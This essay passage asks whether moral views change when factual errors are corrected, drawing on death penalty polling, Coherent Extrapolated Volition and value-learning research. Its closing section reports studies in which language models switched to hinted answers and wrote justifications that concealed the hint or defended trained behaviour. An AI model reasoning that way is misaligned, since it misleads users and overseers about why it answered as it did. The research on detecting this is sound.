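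Baumgartner and De Boef combined hundreds of polls from several decades to try to separate the possible causes of changes in support for the death penalty. Both the homicide rate and the tone of news coverage affected support, and tone seemed to explain more of the recent decline. But tone differs from factual content. For example, newspaper stories that described the defendant's characteristics were more likely to be critical of the death penalty, and such stories may arouse sympathy without correcting any error. Facts alone also don't easily explain why support rebounded to 74% in 2005, since people had not forgotten that courts make mistakes.

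The effect of a single dramatic event is even harder to interpret. Miller (2026) reports in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* that Gallup began its 2026 poll the day after Christa Pike survived an attempted execution in Tennessee. Several campaigners linked the low support to failed executions. But support had been 52% a year earlier, and Gallup regards the 2026 figure as statistically similar.

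Another sign that correcting facts drives moral change would be that people without a strong moral stake accept the correction sooner than people with one. Ordinary polls cannot show this, because they sample different people each time and rarely measure how committed they are.

Political parties are the nearest available substitute, and they did not move together:

| Support for the death penalty | 1994 | 2014 | 2026 |
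|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 49% | 28% |
| Republicans | 9 points higher than in 2014 | 9 points lower than in 1994 | 73% |

The figures for 1994 and 2014 come from Gallup (2014) and those for 2026 from Miller. Both parties' voters could read about the same exonerations, so facts alone do not explain why Democrats changed so much more. Democrats may have heard more about wrongful convictions, or cared more about them. Some Democrats who supported the death penalty also left the party, which would lower average support among Democrats without anyone changing their mind.

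Party loyalty is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Democrats' support for the death penalty had already fallen by 26 points by 2014, two years before the party's platform first called for abolition. Some committed supporters changed course too. George Ryan, a Republican who had voted for the death penalty as a state legislator, stopped executions as governor of Illinois in 2000 after learning that courts had cleared 13 of the state's death row prisoners, though he first objected to the state's errors, not to executions as such.

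If death penalty supporters had replaced deterrence with another supposed benefit after losing the argument about it, this would suggest that their moral view was producing their factual beliefs. There is little sign of this in the reasons they volunteer. In 2003, Gallup found that 11% of supporters mentioned deterrence and another 11% mentioned saving taxpayers money, while 37% gave reasons such as "an eye for an eye". In 2014, 14% mentioned saving money and 35% "an eye for an eye", according to Swift, in *Americans*. The three-point rise in mentions of saving money could easily be chance.

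The argument that the death penalty saves money is probably mistaken, since studies in many states have found that death penalty cases cost more than life imprisonment. Correcting it among supporters who give it as their main reason would show whether they change their position or just cite another benefit, such as public safety.

Most supporters who abandoned deterrence seem to have appealed instead to desert, a moral reason rather than a factual one. They may have switched to the one reason that evidence about crime could not undermine, or they may have started giving the reason they had held all along. The people Ellsworth and Ross interviewed give some support to the second possibility, because they were already saying that the facts about deterrence would not change their position.

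## What people would want if they knew more

If correcting people's factual errors improved their moral views, a powerful AI might serve them better by doing what they would want without those errors than by doing what they ask. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal of this kind for an AI able to reshape the world. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, and the AI would switch to another procedure if it found that people would prefer that one.

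### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains "if we knew more" with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him, because he wants the diamond. Yudkowsky therefore says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

Fred would accept the switch as soon as someone explained it, so Yudkowsky calls the distance between his decision and his volition short. At a medium distance, Fred would agree only after a lot of education and argument, and at a long distance he could not understand his own volition at all. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be more cautious as the distance grows, especially about taking action rather than preventing something.

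Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes a person changed by knowing more, considering more arguments, and gaining self-knowledge and self-control. It warns that the goal is too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very advanced AI. Like the error-correction thesis, it treats moral changes that come from learning facts as one kind of progress.

Fred's case is easy because wanting a diamond gives him no reason to favor box A over box B, so the AI can replace his belief without changing his wish. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, generalizes this method. The AI would separate a person's basic values from their factual beliefs, substitute its own more accurate beliefs, and see what the person would then decide. If moral judgments shape factual beliefs, the values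 and beliefs are harder to separate.

### The fully informed self

Philosophers had already used a similar idea to explain what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally right. People often want things that would disappoint them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt argued that what is good for a person is satisfying the desires they would have if fully informed.

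Peter Railton refined the idea in 1986. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. The essay by crazy88 and a co-author uses an example to show why this differs from what the informed version would want for itself. Someone going to a movie should look up when it starts. A version of them who knew everything would have no wish to look it up, but would still advise the actual person to do so.

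*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this whole approach is unworkable. According to Sobel, people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can distort their judgment of another. The informed self might therefore have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, which could drive it mad. Informed selves from different times in a person's life might also disagree, and any of them might find the actual person's life so limited that death would be better.

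Connie Rosati raised a different problem, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. The informed self needs empathy to grasp how much blunt criticism hurts a person's friends. If the actual person has none, they may not care what this more sensitive version wants for them. Rosati also had a related worry about choosing what kind of person to be. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers it by counting people's ideals among their present motives. Norlin suggests that a theory could ask for only as much knowledge as the person can take in.

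These objections matter less for an AI's goal than for a definition of the good. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a definition must be right in every case, whereas an AI needs only a reasonably reliable way to find out what people value. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern similarly notes that Sobel's argument assumes the informed self must never make a mistake.

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should correct desires. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. But if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it seems those desires cannot be mistaken. Sobel defends the use of informed desires against this objection by arguing that information lets people respond to what an option is really like. That explains why Fred should get box B, but its implications are less clear for someone whose approval of executions never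 depended on what executions achieve.

### When the belief depends on the approval

Suppose a supporter of the death penalty believes that it deters murder, partly because they approve of executing murderers. Suppose also that the belief is false. Research has not settled whether the death penalty deters murder, but an AI that knew far more than people do might be able to settle it. The AI would then have to predict what the supporter would want after learning the truth.

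The supporter might stop approving of executions if that approval had come to depend on the belief in deterrence. The case would then be like Fred's, and the extrapolated supporter would want to abolish the death penalty.

The approval might instead survive, as it seems to have for most of the Americans who stopped believing in deterrence. Fred would be disappointed to find box A empty, which shows that he wanted the diamond, but a supporter who thinks murderers deserve to die need not be disappointed by a study of murder rates. The extrapolated supporter would still want executions, but would have one fewer argument for them.

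The supporter could also find a new factual reason, such as the belief that executions save money. If this is false too, the AI can correct it, and an AI that supplied every relevant fact would eventually correct every false reason. But the supporter could then dwell on true ones, such as the cases in which a released murderer killed again. Knowing more gives people more facts to choose from, so perfect knowledge would not by itself stop their moral views from guiding which facts they think about.

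Nobody has run an experiment that gives people all the relevant facts, so it is hard to say which outcome would be most common. The outcome probably varies between people who now hold the same opinion. An AI that treated every false belief like Fred's would greatly overestimate how many supporters secretly want abolition.

### When the order of the facts matters

The result could also depend on which facts a person learns first. In the coherence network, a settled belief can resist later evidence. Order has no effect in the two-equation model, because the final judgment depends only on the person's values and the total evidence.

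Suppose that executions deter murder and that courts execute innocent people. A person with no view on any of this learns the two facts one at a time, and their beliefs settle before they learn the second. The links and decay are the same as in the earlier example, but the evidence for each fact is a steady input of 0.1, a third as strong as the essay. If the person learns about the innocent prisoners first, they end up thinking that the death penalty is wrong (0.65) and doubting that it deters murder (−0.23), despite the evidence that it does. If they learn about deterrence first, they end up approving of the death penalty and doubting that courts execute innocent people.

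A defender of extrapolation could object that someone who doubts a true fact does not yet know it. If the AI makes the person accept both facts completely, with activations fixed at 1, the facts pull the moral judgment equally in opposite directions, and it returns to 0 whichever fact comes first. But people also have moral beliefs that no fact settles. Suppose we add "murderers deserve to die", with a link of −0.2 to "the death penalty is wrong". The first fact moves both beliefs, and each then keeps the other from moving back when the second fact arrives.

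| What the person learns | "The death penalty is wrong", innocent prisoners first | "The death penalty is wrong", deterrence first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence for both facts | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| Both facts, fully accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Both facts, fully accepted, with the belief about what murderers deserve | 0.50 | −0.50 |

In the last row, two people know the same facts and disagree about the death penalty only because they learned them in a different order. Real people may be much less sensitive to order than this small network. But the example shows that "what this person would want if they knew more" may have more than one answer.

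Sobel mentions a similar difficulty in finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A tester can vary the order of the flavors so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always affect the same one. This works if the person has a stable preference that the toothpaste only distorts. But averaging 0.50 and −0.50 gives a neutral view that the person would not hold after either order.

Yudkowsky has a partial answer. He says an extrapolation has "spread" when it could end in several different places, and he wants the AI to calculate the spread and leave people's options open where it is large. The essay by crazy88 and a co-author discusses another method, based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate several versions of a person who had developed along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. This would produce a decision, but the decision could depend on which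 versions were included.

### Removing the bias as well as the error

"Knowing more" could mean that the AI gives a person accurate evidence and lets them weigh it. It then matters whether the AI also removes their bias in weighing it. In the two-equation model, suppose the supporter's values contribute −1 to how wrong they think executions are, and accurate evidence puts the harm of executions at 2. Forward influence is 0.6, as before.

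Without reverse influence, the supporter accepts the full harm of 2, and their moral judgment becomes −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2, which is mild disapproval. With reverse influence of 0.5, they accept a harm of only 0.71, and their judgment is −0.57, so they still approve. Whether the supporter approves after seeing the same evidence therefore depends on whether the AI leaves the bias in place.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to do more than correct facts about the outside world. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and made up the explanation afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolated a Fred with less hatred, that Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes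 that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, though this is a medium-distance extrapolation.

Arbital gives a milder example, in which someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes their motives are kind. If they could see a record of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. Defenders of the proposal can therefore reply that full knowledge includes knowledge of one's own biases. An extrapolated supporter of the death penalty would know that their belief in deterrence came partly from their approval of executions.

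This reply works well for the belief in deterrence, because few people would stay confident in a belief after learning that they held it for reasons unrelated to its truth. It works less well for the approval itself, because people who learn what lies behind a moral view will change it only if they disapprove of what they find. Fred gives up his plan because he already condemns the hatred behind it. A supporter who discovers that a conviction about justice lies behind their belief in deterrence may be content with that conviction.

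### People who approve of biased beliefs

Some people also approve of the bias itself. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (2021), Cusimano and Lombrozo gave 839 Americans one of six stories in which the evidence favored one belief and morality favored another. In one story, Adam's childhood friend John is under investigation because campus police found cocaine in the dorm room where he lives alone. People have seen John with drug dealers, but he asks Adam to believe he is innocent.

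Participants estimated what an advanced AI would conclude if it had all of Adam's information but none of his attachments, and then what Adam ought to believe. If they had thought people should simply follow the evidence, the two answers would have been the same. On average across the six stories, participants thought the AI would give the morally preferable belief a 31% chance of being true, but that the person in the story ought to give it 41%. Just over half (53%) recommended more optimism than the AI's estimate, and about 17% recommended a belief outside the range they themselves considered consistent with the evidence.

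The story with the largest gap was about a newlywed who reads that 70% of marriages like his end in divorce. In a later study, 142 participants judged this husband and a friend of his after agreeing that both men had practically the same evidence and that this evidence made divorce more likely than not. On a seven-point scale, they rated the husband as more justified in believing he had no chance of divorce (5.24) than in believing he had a 70% chance (4.05). They even thought he had better evidence for the first belief.

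The beliefs participants recommended were usually close to what they thought the evidence supported. In a story about whether a woman at a medical practice was a surgeon or a nurse, their recommendations did not reliably differ from what they thought the evidence supported. Cusimano warned in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial* that the studies show what people think is right, not whether they reason that way themselves. Later work by Cusimano and Lombrozo did find people condoning moral bias in their own beliefs.

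These findings raise a problem for Yudkowsky's condition that the AI should extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated". Under this condition, the AI checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count toward his volition before it works out what his volition is. This works well for Fred's hatred of Steve, which he would rather leave out. But suppose Adam thinks that loyalty requires him to believe in John's innocence, and wants the AI to respect that. If the AI does so, the extrapolated Adam knows less than he could, and if it refuses, it imposes a rule about belief that Adam rejects.

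Yudkowsky's remarks on wisdom suggest that the AI could ask what Adam would count as wise if he knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting, wiser Adam the same question. It couldn't start by asking what Adam would count as wise if he were wiser, because it would already need to know what counts as wiser. But this method puts knowledge first, so Adam's present wish to protect his belief doesn't affect the first step. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* objects more generally that the proposal has no theory of what in a person is capable of becoming wise. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Adam's loyalty is a bias to remove or part of the wisdom to keep.

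The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because people can want to believe something without wanting others to act on it. The newlywed might want to go on believing in his marriage and still want his lawyer to plan for a divorce. Participants judged only what people in the stories should believe, and many of the reasons for optimism, such as loyalty or a spouse's well-being, do not apply to an AI's private estimate of the facts. An AI could use the accurate odds without telling the newlywed what they are.

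The stories were also about friends, spouses, pupils and strangers, not public policies. A voter has no obligation to believe in deterrence like the one Adam has to John. In *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, a review of this research, Cusimano and Lombrozo note that many scholars would let values decide whether to develop a vaccine, but not whether to believe that it is safe. A death penalty supporter who accepts that distinction would not object to the AI correcting a belief about murder rates.

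### Acting only where wishes agree

Defenders also reply that the AI would act only where extrapolated wishes converge. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and leave the toppings alone. If fully informed supporters and opponents of the death penalty still disagreed, it would leave that question alone too. A mistake in extrapolating some supporters' wishes would then do limited harm.

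The more knowledge brings people's wishes into agreement, the more often the AI could act. Yudkowsky lists different guesses about simple facts among the sources of disagreement, and expects people's wishes to agree more once they know the answers. The influence of moral judgments on factual beliefs is a reason to expect less agreement than he does, because correcting people's beliefs about deterrence, for example, may not resolve the moral disagreement that shaped those beliefs.

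Convergence also doesn't protect against a bias that nearly everyone shares and approves of. People with opposite biases would block each other's mistaken wishes, but people with the same bias would agree, and the AI would treat their agreement as permission to act. Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI if necessary, but a judge with the same bias might see nothing wrong.

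Leaving a question alone also favors one side. In a state that already executes people, an AI that waited for supporters and opponents of the death penalty to agree would leave the executions in place, as supporters want.

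## What stated factual reasons tell a value learner

To do what people would want if they knew more, an AI would first have to learn what they value now. Nobody can write out a complete list of human values, so researchers build value learners, AI systems that infer what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. The factual reasons people give for their moral views seem especially useful, because they appear to show which views would change if the facts turned out differently.

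### Working backwards from choices

Most value learners assume that people tend to choose what their values favor, given what they believe. If a driver who knows the area takes a longer road with less traffic, the learner can infer that the driver minds traffic more than distance. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest application, which learned travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on these preferences improved overall route quality by 16–24%.

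A common model of choice gives each option a probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is how good the person expects the result to be and α is how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 0, the person chooses at random. The learner considers many possible sets of values and favors those that would make the person's actual choices likely.

People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. In the basic framework that Rawat and Rust set out, one set of probabilities describes both how the world works and what the person expects, so nobody holds a false belief. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) drops this assumption. In one example, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. The person may prefer the cafe and have gone the long way to avoid a tempting donut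 shop, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The paper's program calculates how likely each explanation is. Forty people who were shown the route offered the same kinds of explanation.

Watching more choices of the same kind may not separate a person's beliefs from their values, because a stronger belief can make up for a weaker value. Suppose two voters both assign executions a moral harm of 50. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that executions deter murder and would value that benefit at 100. The second thinks the chance is 50% but would value the benefit at only 20. Both expect a benefit of 10, so both oppose the death penalty. If they learned that executions do deter murder, the first would switch sides, while the second would still object because a benefit of 20 is less than the harm. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026)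 reports the same difficulty in a statistical model of uncertain choices. A learner can estimate expected benefits quite precisely from the choices but can learn little about beliefs and values separately.

The problem is worse if the learner does not know how well the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a set of values plus a "planner" that turns those values into actions, biases included. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner. For example, a senator who votes to abolish the death penalty may oppose executions and act sensibly, or may love executions and always do the opposite of what would bring them about.

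The second explanation is absurd, but a learner cannot reject it for being more complicated. It reverses both the values and the planner in the first explanation, so it takes about as long to describe. An even simpler explanation is that the senator values nothing and happens to vote this way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner must start with some assumptions about what people value or how they reason, because it cannot get these from watching them.

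Asking the senator for reasons does not avoid this, because giving a reason is also behavior. The learner still has to assume something about how the reasons people give relate to their values.

### Beliefs that depend on values

Models that allow for false beliefs usually assume that those beliefs do not depend on the person's values. Evans and colleagues treat the two as independent before the learner sees any choices, so at that point knowing that someone loves noodles does not help the learner predict whether they think the noodle shop is open. This assumption is reasonable for restaurants but not for the death penalty, where people's moral judgments and factual beliefs tend to match.

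Other models also separate beliefs from values. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) describes ideal reasoners who never engage in wishful thinking. It sketches how to add it but leaves the details to later work. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) presents a method that can recover people's goals even if their beliefs are wrong, but it represents goals and beliefs as separate components.

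*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI systems should at least not worsen the factual errors that influence people's preferences, and should perhaps help reduce them. It cites earlier research in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed the kind of education they preferred. This influence of factual beliefs on preferences may be much weaker for views on the death penalty.

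In the two-equation model's earlier example of purely reverse influence with a strength of 0.5, people who rate the harm of executions one unit higher than others do will, on average, also judge executions one unit more wrong. A learner that assumed only forward influence would expect a one-unit correction to someone's belief about harm to change their moral judgment by one unit, but the correction would not change the judgment at all.

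### What "it does not deter" reveals

Developers have begun to use people's reasons as well as their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a way to derive a constitution, a list of principles for an AI to follow, from people's stated reasons and values. Of 51 participants, 41 personally preferred the result to a constitution produced by another method. But people can like a set of principles even if the stated reasons it was derived from did not lead anyone to their views.

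Suppose that of 100 opponents of the death penalty, half object on principle and half object only because they think executions do not deter murder. If one of them says "it does not deter," a value learner has to infer whether that person's objection depends on this belief.

If there are 50 people who object only because of deterrence and 50 principled opponents, and 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second would say this, then 40 people from the first group and five from the second would say it. The learner should therefore be 89% sure (40 out of 45) that the speaker's objection rests on deterrence. But if reverse influence raises the share of principled opponents who say it to 60%, then 30 of them would say it, and they may well be sincere. The learner should then be only 57% sure (40 out of 70).

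In the first case, someone who objects because of deterrence is eight times as likely to make the statement as someone who objects on principle. In the second, they are only a third more likely to make it. If 80% of the principled opponents made it too, the statement would not help distinguish the two kinds of objection.

The difference affects what the AI expects if the facts change. Suppose new research proves that executions prevent murders, and everyone accepts it. The people who objected only because of deterrence drop their objection, and the principled opponents do not. The table gives the number of people, among those who had said "it does not deter", whom each learner expects to change their minds:

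| | No reverse influence (45 people say it) | Reverse influence (70 people say it) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that assumes no reverse influence | 40 | 62 |
| Learner that assumes reverse influence | 26 | 40 |
| People who really change their minds | 40 | 40 |

Which learner is right depends on whether people's moral judgments influence their factual beliefs. If they do, the learner that ignores this influence wrongly predicts that 22 principled opponents will accept executions. If they don't, the learner that assumes this influence disregards the real reasons given by 14 people.

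More data can make the first error worse. Suppose the learner isn't given the fact that opponents divide evenly and has to estimate the split from what they say. If 70 out of 100 opponents mention deterrence, and the learner still assumes that only 10% of principled opponents would do so, it will estimate that about 86% of all opponents object because of deterrence. For anyone who mentions deterrence, it will put the probability that this is their real reason at 98%.

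Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the people Ellsworth and Ross interviewed tended to endorse every reason on their own side. So 10% is probably too low for principled opponents, at least when an interviewer offers them a list of reasons.

### Arguments for views people never held

The example assumes that people at least know which side they are on. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that people can give reasons for a moral position they have just rejected. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

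The researchers had glued a slip of paper over part of the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that governments should be allowed to do so. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

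For slightly under half of the reversed answers, participants either corrected the answer or later said that something had seemed wrong. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed the reversal about 31% of the time.

Three raters then estimated each person's position from transcripts of these arguments, without knowing the original answers. When people had missed a reversal, the raters' estimates correlated 0.71 with the reversed answers. A value learner that checked people's ratings against their reasons would therefore have found a good match, even though the ratings were the opposite of what people had originally given.

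The experiment shows that a person can argue fluently for a view without having reached it through that argument. It does not show that people invent all their moral reasons. The participants had good grounds to trust a form with their own marks on it, and many of the issues have reasonable arguments on both sides. People were also more likely to notice that an answer had been reversed if they had agreed or disagreed strongly.

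The result also fits poorly with the idea that moral reactions stay fixed while factual beliefs adjust to them. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. Asking for reasons may also change what people value. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that in similar experiments on other kinds of choice, people sometimes come to like the option swapped in for their original choice more. If a value learner attributed the wrong view to someone, asking them to explain that view could persuade them of it.

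### Finding out what a view rests on

The most direct remedy is to ask people what would change their minds. In the example with reverse influence, the learner could ask the 70 people who mentioned deterrence whether they would accept executions if they deterred murder. If 80% of each group answered correctly, 32 people who objected because of deterrence would say yes, and so would six principled opponents. The learner could then be 84% sure that anyone who said yes objected because of deterrence, up from 57%. But if half of the principled opponents said yes to seem open-minded, the figure would be 68%.

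Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, regard such questions as a real but partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. They would instead require AI systems to be factually accurate regardless of what people prefer to hear. This would help keep a system from adopting its users' false beliefs, but it would not show which moral views depend on those beliefs.

A second remedy is to vary the facts. The learner could describe two imaginary states that differ only in whether executions deter murder, and ask people to judge the death penalty in each. Someone who condemns it in both seems to object to something other than its failure to deter. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching people in many environments can resolve some of the ambiguity about their values if they always choose what is best by those values. It may not resolve any if the learner doesn't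 know how they reason.

People may not accept the imaginary facts, just as many students did not believe that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. An opponent who cannot imagine executions deterring anyone will condemn them in both states and look principled, even if the objection rests on deterrence. Taking stated reasons at face value causes the opposite error, making principled people look as if they care mainly about consequences. A learner that used both methods might therefore get a rough upper and lower limit on how many objections rest on deterrence.

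The learner could also wait for people to correct their own mistakes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the values of someone who is still learning to act on them. They prove that some methods work if the person's choices improve in certain ways over time, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The assumption that choices improve suits someone learning to play a game, who soon finds out which moves fail, but a voter who is wrong about deterrence gets almost no feedback and may never improve.

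### Modeling how people form beliefs

A third remedy is to design the learner to account for people's beliefs. Researchers already have reason to do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people compare an AI's outputs and training steers the AI toward the ones they prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that these preferences depend on how capable people think the AI is. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who assumes the car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference could send a less skillful car over the edge. In a study with human participants, simple interventions that changed beliefs about the AI's abilities also changed preferences.

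In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) show how a learner could use people's factual beliefs to infer their values. They describe an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Because these viewers approved, the training rewarded the wrong behavior. If the AI had known what the viewers believed, it could have concluded that they valued grasping the ball, not placing a hand in front of it.

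In this theory, a person's rating is a sum over features of the AI's behavior. Each feature adds the amount the person believes is present, multiplied by how much they like it. The learner has the first number and solves for the second. Some ambiguity remains if raters see too few combinations of features. For example, if every case they judge involves both grasping and lifting, their ratings cannot show which of the two they like.

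The method also assumes that the learner knows everything about how people arrive at their ratings except what they value. This may be realistic for the robot hand, because the camera angle fools people whatever they think of grasping. It is much less realistic if approving of executions makes a person more likely to believe that executions deter murder, because the learner would have to know the person's values before it could work out the belief.

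Researchers could add reverse influence to the model, but they would have to estimate its strength from experiments like the one with the capital punishment essays. The strength probably differs between people and topics. If the estimate is too high, the learner will dismiss honest reasons.

### Asking about values directly

A fourth remedy is to skip the factual reasons and ask people what they care about. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a GPT-4 chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should answer difficult questions, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asked participants what they pay attention to when they make similar choices. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect.

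The method leaves out considerations that matter only as a means to something else. For example, people choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend want it to be open and may want it to feel intimate, but only the wish for intimacy reflects something they value. The chatbot summarized each person's values on a card. Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.

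The interviews took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. This is encouraging, but the choice blindness experiment suggests people might also endorse a card that gets their values wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may affect the stories and that they do not know how easily a convincing story could sway participants.

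Factual reasons also still influence the interview when they are removed from the answer. Suppose a principled opponent of the death penalty begins by saying that it does not deter murder. The chatbot might ask why deterrence matters, and the person might sincerely reply that they want to protect potential victims. The resulting card would describe something the person values, but not the reason they object to executions. An AI guided by that card might favor the death penalty if it found that executions save lives. The chatbot could catch the mistake by asking whether the person would then accept executions, but the person would again only be predicting their own reaction.

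### Language models that rationalize

Language models could introduce errors of their own when they interview people or interpret their reasons. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored one answer. The models sometimes switched to that answer and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. They trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. Before a model had written any reasoning, these detectors predicted rationalization as well as another language model did after reading all of the reasoning. Detectors applied after the reasoning did better than that model.

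Training can have a similar effect. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a small model trained toward certain behavior later produced plausible justifications for that behavior when its instructions required the opposite. A model's written justification may be as poor a guide to what produced its answer as a person's can be, though neither result shows that a model wishes for anything.

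Language models are still not good substitutes for people in research on motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models and found that the models did not reproduce the human pattern unless they were told to play a particular kind of person. A developer who tested a value learner on simulated voters could therefore miss the errors that real voters would cause.

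Researchers who try to infer a language model's values face the same difficulty as with people. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences in games together with their quirks, such as a tendency to repeat earlier moves. It, too, assumes that the preferences and quirks are independent.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are the ones behind its choices. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, but recommends an umbrella more often on the days when it does rain. Its choices must then reflect information that its stated belief leaves out, because if it were acting on that belief, its recommendations on those days would be unrelated to whether it rained. But the test would not detect a belief distorted by a value if the model acted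 on that belief.
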